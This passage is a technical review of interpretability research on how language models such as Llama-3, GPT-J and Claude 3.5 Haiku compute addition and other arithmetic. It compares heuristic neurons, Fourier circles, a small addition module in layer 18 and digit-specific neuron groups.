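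The study patched individual neurons in four models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J), using only prompts that each model answers correctly. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons in each middle or late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer, were enough to preserve most of the correct token's score. The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of operands. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the scores of the tokens for those numbers. It therefore helps with 226−68 = 158 and with many other problems.

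The paper calls this a direct heuristic. It calls others indirect heuristics, where a neuron responds to one operand and its vector often holds features for later layers instead of raising result tokens. An automatic procedure matched a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activate the neuron most overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that fit the rule. It found a rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator. The paper concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising individual problems or following a general algorithm. It also finds that this was already the main mechanism early in training.

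The strength of this evidence depends partly on how faithfulness is calculated. The selected heads and MLPs have a faithfulness of 0.96, a score based on the correct token's logit divided by the highest logit. The faithfulness figures of Mamidanna and colleagues are instead shares of correct answers. If the correct token has a logit of 19.6 and another has 20, the ratio is 0.98 even though the answer is wrong. Adding 10 to every logit would also change the ratio without changing any prediction.

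### One answer from many overlapping sets

Neurons that each raise the logits of a set of answers can together promote the right one, even if no single neuron represents it. Suppose three neurons are active for "6+8=". One raises the logits of all even numbers, another those of 4, 9, 14, 19 and every fifth number after that, and the third those of the numbers from 10 to 19. Only 14 is in all three sets, so it is the only number whose logit all three neurons raise.

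If each neuron adds 2 to the logit of every number in its set, 14 gets 6 because it belongs to three sets. The numbers 12, 19 and 24 each belong to two sets and get 4, so 14 is 7.4 times as probable as any of them. But without the neuron for 10 to 19, 14 would tie with 4, 24, 34 and every other number that ends in 4.

The neuron for even numbers would activate the same way after "2+2=" or "30+58=", so its activation alone doesn't show that the sum is 14. The neurons that Nguyễn examined for "7+2=" combine in a similar way. If the neurons are in different layers, the logit lens may show several plausible numbers before one becomes clearly more likely than the rest.

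### Numbers on circles

The sets in this example repeat at regular intervals or cover a range, and another group of accounts describes both with waves. A Fourier feature of period T represents a number n by the point

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

The digit circles that Levy and Geva probed are a special case of Fourier features, with a period of 10 for the units digit. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that models add numbers with such features. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* points out that they studied models fine-tuned on arithmetic, so their results might not have applied to ordinary pretrained models.

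In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found number circles in GPT-J and combined them into a helix. A point traces a helix when it moves around a circle and along a straight line at the same time. The position along the line gives the number's size, and the circles give its remainders. According to *Modular Arithmetic*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add numbers represented this way with a "Clock" algorithm, which earlier work had found in small transformers.

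The Clock algorithm adds angles, as one does when moving the hand of a clock forward. The table shows this for 6+8.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° (504° less a full turn) | 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

Adding the two points as vectors does not add their angles. That takes products, since

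cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

Attention can bring cos A and cos B to the final position, and an MLP can then multiply them, which a linear operation cannot do. This calculation is easier in Llama because each neuron's activation is the product of a gate and an "up" value.

To turn the circles into an answer, suppose that the output vector of each number c contains the point for c along the same two directions. Its dot product with the point for 14 is then cos(2π(c − 14)/T). Adding the four periods with equal weight gives each candidate the score

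S(c) = Σ cos(2π(c − 14)/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

These scores are an illustration and do not come from any model.

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 3.31 |
| 12 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 13 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 19 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
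| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

On the largest circle, 13 is only 0.002 behind 14, so a little noise could reverse their order. The small circles separate these neighbours clearly but cannot separate 14 from 24. The sum peaks at 14, with 4 and 24 close behind. A model that worked this way would be more likely to miss by 10 than by 1, which is the pattern Levy and Geva found in Llama's mistakes.

The number 114 ties with 14 because 100 is a multiple of all four periods. A line for size does not solve this by itself, because a score that rises with c would be highest for the largest number. Circles with longer periods could separate the two. Adding circles of period 20 and 50 increases 14's margin over the other numbers below 100. With them, 14 scores 6, its closest competitors (34, 54, 74 and 94) score 3.50, and 24 scores 3.12.

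### An addition module in layer 18

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced such circles to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested the model on ordinary addition of numbers from 1 to 100 and on questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as which month comes six months after August.

They first searched for a few directions at the final position that control the sum. They replaced only the state's components along these directions with those from another prompt, and adjusted the directions until the model gave the other prompt's answer. After the MLP in layer 18 of 32, replacing the components along 16 directions out of 4,096 produced that answer in 96.6% of test cases for addition. Just before this MLP, other small sets of directions could be used to change one input at a time, which worked in more than 93% of cases for the calendar and clock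 questions but only 62–64% for addition. This worked much less well after the MLP.

The directions probably don't just push the model towards a particular token, because patching the same content into different prompts led to different tokens. When Feucht and colleagues patched "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, and when they patched 6+8 into a month question, it tended to answer February.

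The patches from months to addition produced the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large. These larger answers resemble the tie between 14 and 114 in the illustration. Month questions never need a hundreds digit, so the patched state may leave it undetermined. The model also seems to compute many sums that it then fails to use. When it answered a month question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the patch produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases.

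Weekdays fit less neatly. To predict the weekday results, Feucht and colleagues had to assume that Monday counts as 5. They chose this offset after seeing the data, and they say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

For addition, only 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, passed the threshold for having fixed vectors that lie largely within the sum directions.

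| Change to layer 18 | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| Keep only the 28 neurons | 86.4% |
| Remove the 28 neurons | 24.1% |
| Reverse the sign of the 28 neurons | 3.0% |

The neurons divide into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the sum at its cluster's period, and the neuron's vector points along the circle of the same period. Within a cluster, the vectors add up to one that points to the sum's remainder modulo that period. Removing only the two neurons with period 2, which separate odd from even, shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the new errors involved two large operands, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

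In the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one input through the gate and the other through the up value, as the product formula suggests. For ordinary addition, the gate and up values both depend on both operands. This is consistent with multiplying trigonometric terms, but it does not show that each neuron computes one of them.

Directly changing the circles gave weaker evidence. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on addition, then moved the state's point on each circle to the position of a different sum. On average, the model's predictions shifted to match, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. Even then, predictions for some prompts, such as the one about three months after January, hardly changed. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the paper, acknowledges in its summary, *A Geometric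 Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, that this leaves the account incomplete.

The later layers may also use information about the sum that lies outside these circles. The probes' directions may also differ from the ones the model uses. If the two are at an angle θ, an edit that gives the probe the desired reading moves the state only cos²θ as far as necessary along the model's direction, or about a tenth as far when θ is 72°. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the probes' directions overlap substantially with the sum directions. Circles ten times too large also make the state unnatural, which can cause later layers to behave unusually.

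*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) trained similar probes on fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the layer-18 circles were sharper than in the original model. This suggests that fine-tuning builds on the existing circles.

If the account is right, Llama-3.1-8B has computed most of the sum by the end of block 18, several blocks before the correct token usually enters the logit lens's top three. Comparing the circle directions with the number tokens' output vectors at each layer would show how much of the conversion from sum to output token remains.

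### Rough size and exact digits

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two parallel paths in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Modular Arithmetic*'s summary, one path estimates the size of the result and the other finds its last digit.

For 42+35, the second path gives a last digit of 7, which leaves 67, 77, 87 and so on. The rough estimate only has to be closer to 77 than to 67 or 87, so anything between 72 and 82 works. An estimate of 84 would produce 87, another error of exactly 10. The Claude feature for sums ending in 95, described earlier, may work in the same way.

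*Modular Arithmetic* instead groups MLP neurons by digit. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B 1,000 three-digit additions without carries and measured how well each neuron's activation distinguishes the calculations in one column, such as 7+1 from 4+3 in the units. The neurons above a threshold form that digit's group. They then patched the activations of one group at a time in layers 15–24. For example, patching the units group from 261+512 = 773 into 347+231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

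| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number. A random error would rarely produce that number, so even the lower rates are evidence that the groups influence different digits. The separation is incomplete, however. In Llama-3-8B, patching the units group raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the units and tens digits changed.

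Together, the groups include an average of 60.3% of the neurons in each layer. The selection only requires a neuron's activation to vary with a digit, and many neurons may do that without contributing to the answer.

The pattern is different in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. At the first answer digit, its hundreds group contains 70–90% of the neurons in each layer and lasts through the final layer. The tens group shrinks sharply after layer 31, and there is no units group. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models that write one digit at a time give most weight to the next column when they estimate a carry.

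### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Several of these accounts may describe the same neurons in different terms.

| A neuron responds to | Heuristic | Circle | Digit group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even sums | Remainder after division by 2 | Period 2 | Units |
| Sums such as 4, 9, 14 and 19 | Remainder after division by 5 | Period 5 | Units |
| Sums from 900 to 999 | Range of results | A period longer than 100 | Hundreds |

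*Modular Arithmetic* gives examples of the first and last kinds. In Llama-3-8B, a neuron in the units group responds to whether the sum is even, and one in the hundreds group responds to sums from 900 to 999. The researchers examined a small number of neurons by eye and suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit calculations. The two paths in Claude fit the same scheme, with short periods for the last digit and long periods for the rough size.

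Not every neuron fits all the descriptions. The neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 covers several tens, so it does not follow a single digit. If it had a period of 100, it would also have to respond between 250 and 280. A combination of waves can produce any such range, but then the circles only describe the neuron and no longer predict its behaviour.

The neuron counts differ so much mostly because each study selected neurons differently. The 28 neurons write into the sum directions in one layer, the 200 per layer have the largest effects when patched, and the digit groups include every neuron whose activation distinguishes the column calculations well enough. A small group of neurons could do most of the addition while many others respond to its result.

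Researchers disagree more about carries. Suppose we patch the units group from 347+415 = 762 into 347+231 = 578. If the model adds each column separately, the answer should become 572. If long circles hold the approximate total and short ones hold the last digit, the answer should become 582, the closest number to 578 that ends in 2. Over many such pairs, the closest number would be the lower candidate about half the time and the higher one otherwise, so circles predict that both should gain. *Modular Arithmetic* found that in Llama-3-8B, answers like 572 gained clearly more than answers like 582. The patch therefore transferred the digit without its carry, which favours separate columns. Most of the evidence for circles in Llama comes from much smaller sums, so the model may rely more on columns when the numbers have three digits.

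Whether the model follows an algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined. Neurons that respond to remainders seem to implement unrelated rules when studied one by one, but 28 of them together can carry out modular addition at several periods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* finds important neurons throughout the second half of Llama-3-8B, while Feucht and colleagues place most of the addition in one layer. The later neurons might read the sum from layer 18 and make matching tokens more likely. If so, removing the 28 neurons should disrupt the later neurons' activation patterns, including that of the neuron for results between 150 and 180.

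Subtraction would also help to distinguish between the accounts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, about 45% of the important neurons for each operator matter for that operator alone. *Modular Arithmetic* compared the top 100 neurons of each digit group and found that addition and subtraction share only 9–20% of them. This is less overlap than one might expect if the model adds by turning around a circle, since subtracting would be turning the other way.

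### Symbols, words and code

The same calculation can appear as "42+35=", a word problem or a line of Python. Stolfo and colleagues first compared arithmetic questions given to GPT-J with the numbers written as digits and as words. Half of the 400 most influential entries in layer 19's MLP output, which has 4,096 entries, were the same for both formats. The overlap with arithmetic questions was only 22–23% when GPT-J just had to repeat a number from the prompt, and about 10% for factual questions, as expected by chance.

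In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) extended the comparison to symbols, word problems and code in Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models. They ranked the MLP neurons separately for each format by how much patching them changed the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50–100 neurons per layer. For addition and subtraction, the neurons shared by the top 100–500 or so per layer in each ranking were enough to preserve nearly all of the correct token's score. Removing the shared neurons lowered that score quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

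The model sometimes solved a problem in one format but not in another. This was common for multiplication, where Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of problems in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful prompt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

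Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same neurons in different states. Their experiment shows that these neurons can supply the answer in both formats, but not why they were in the wrong state on the failed prompt. If the neurons write the result, copying their activations amounts to copying the answer, whether the original error came from a misread question, a missing operand or the addition itself.

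The neurons' roles are less stable than their membership in the shared group. Using the rules from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Naganna and colleagues assigned each shared neuron to one or more families in each format, such as result range or operand remainder. For addition in Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats. The average over the four operators was 30.6%. This test is strict, because one extra family counts as a mismatch. On average, the families assigned in two formats overlapped by 75%, measured as the shared families divided by all the families assigned in either format. Many neurons keep part of their role, but Naganna and colleagues' claim that they consistently belong to the same families is too strong.

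These results fit the view of Mamidanna and colleagues that word problems and code need further components to interpret the text. Naganna and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3-8B, and in all three formats the probes first identified the answer more than half the time at layer 19, always at the final position. The addition therefore seems to happen in much the same place across formats, with many of the same neurons.
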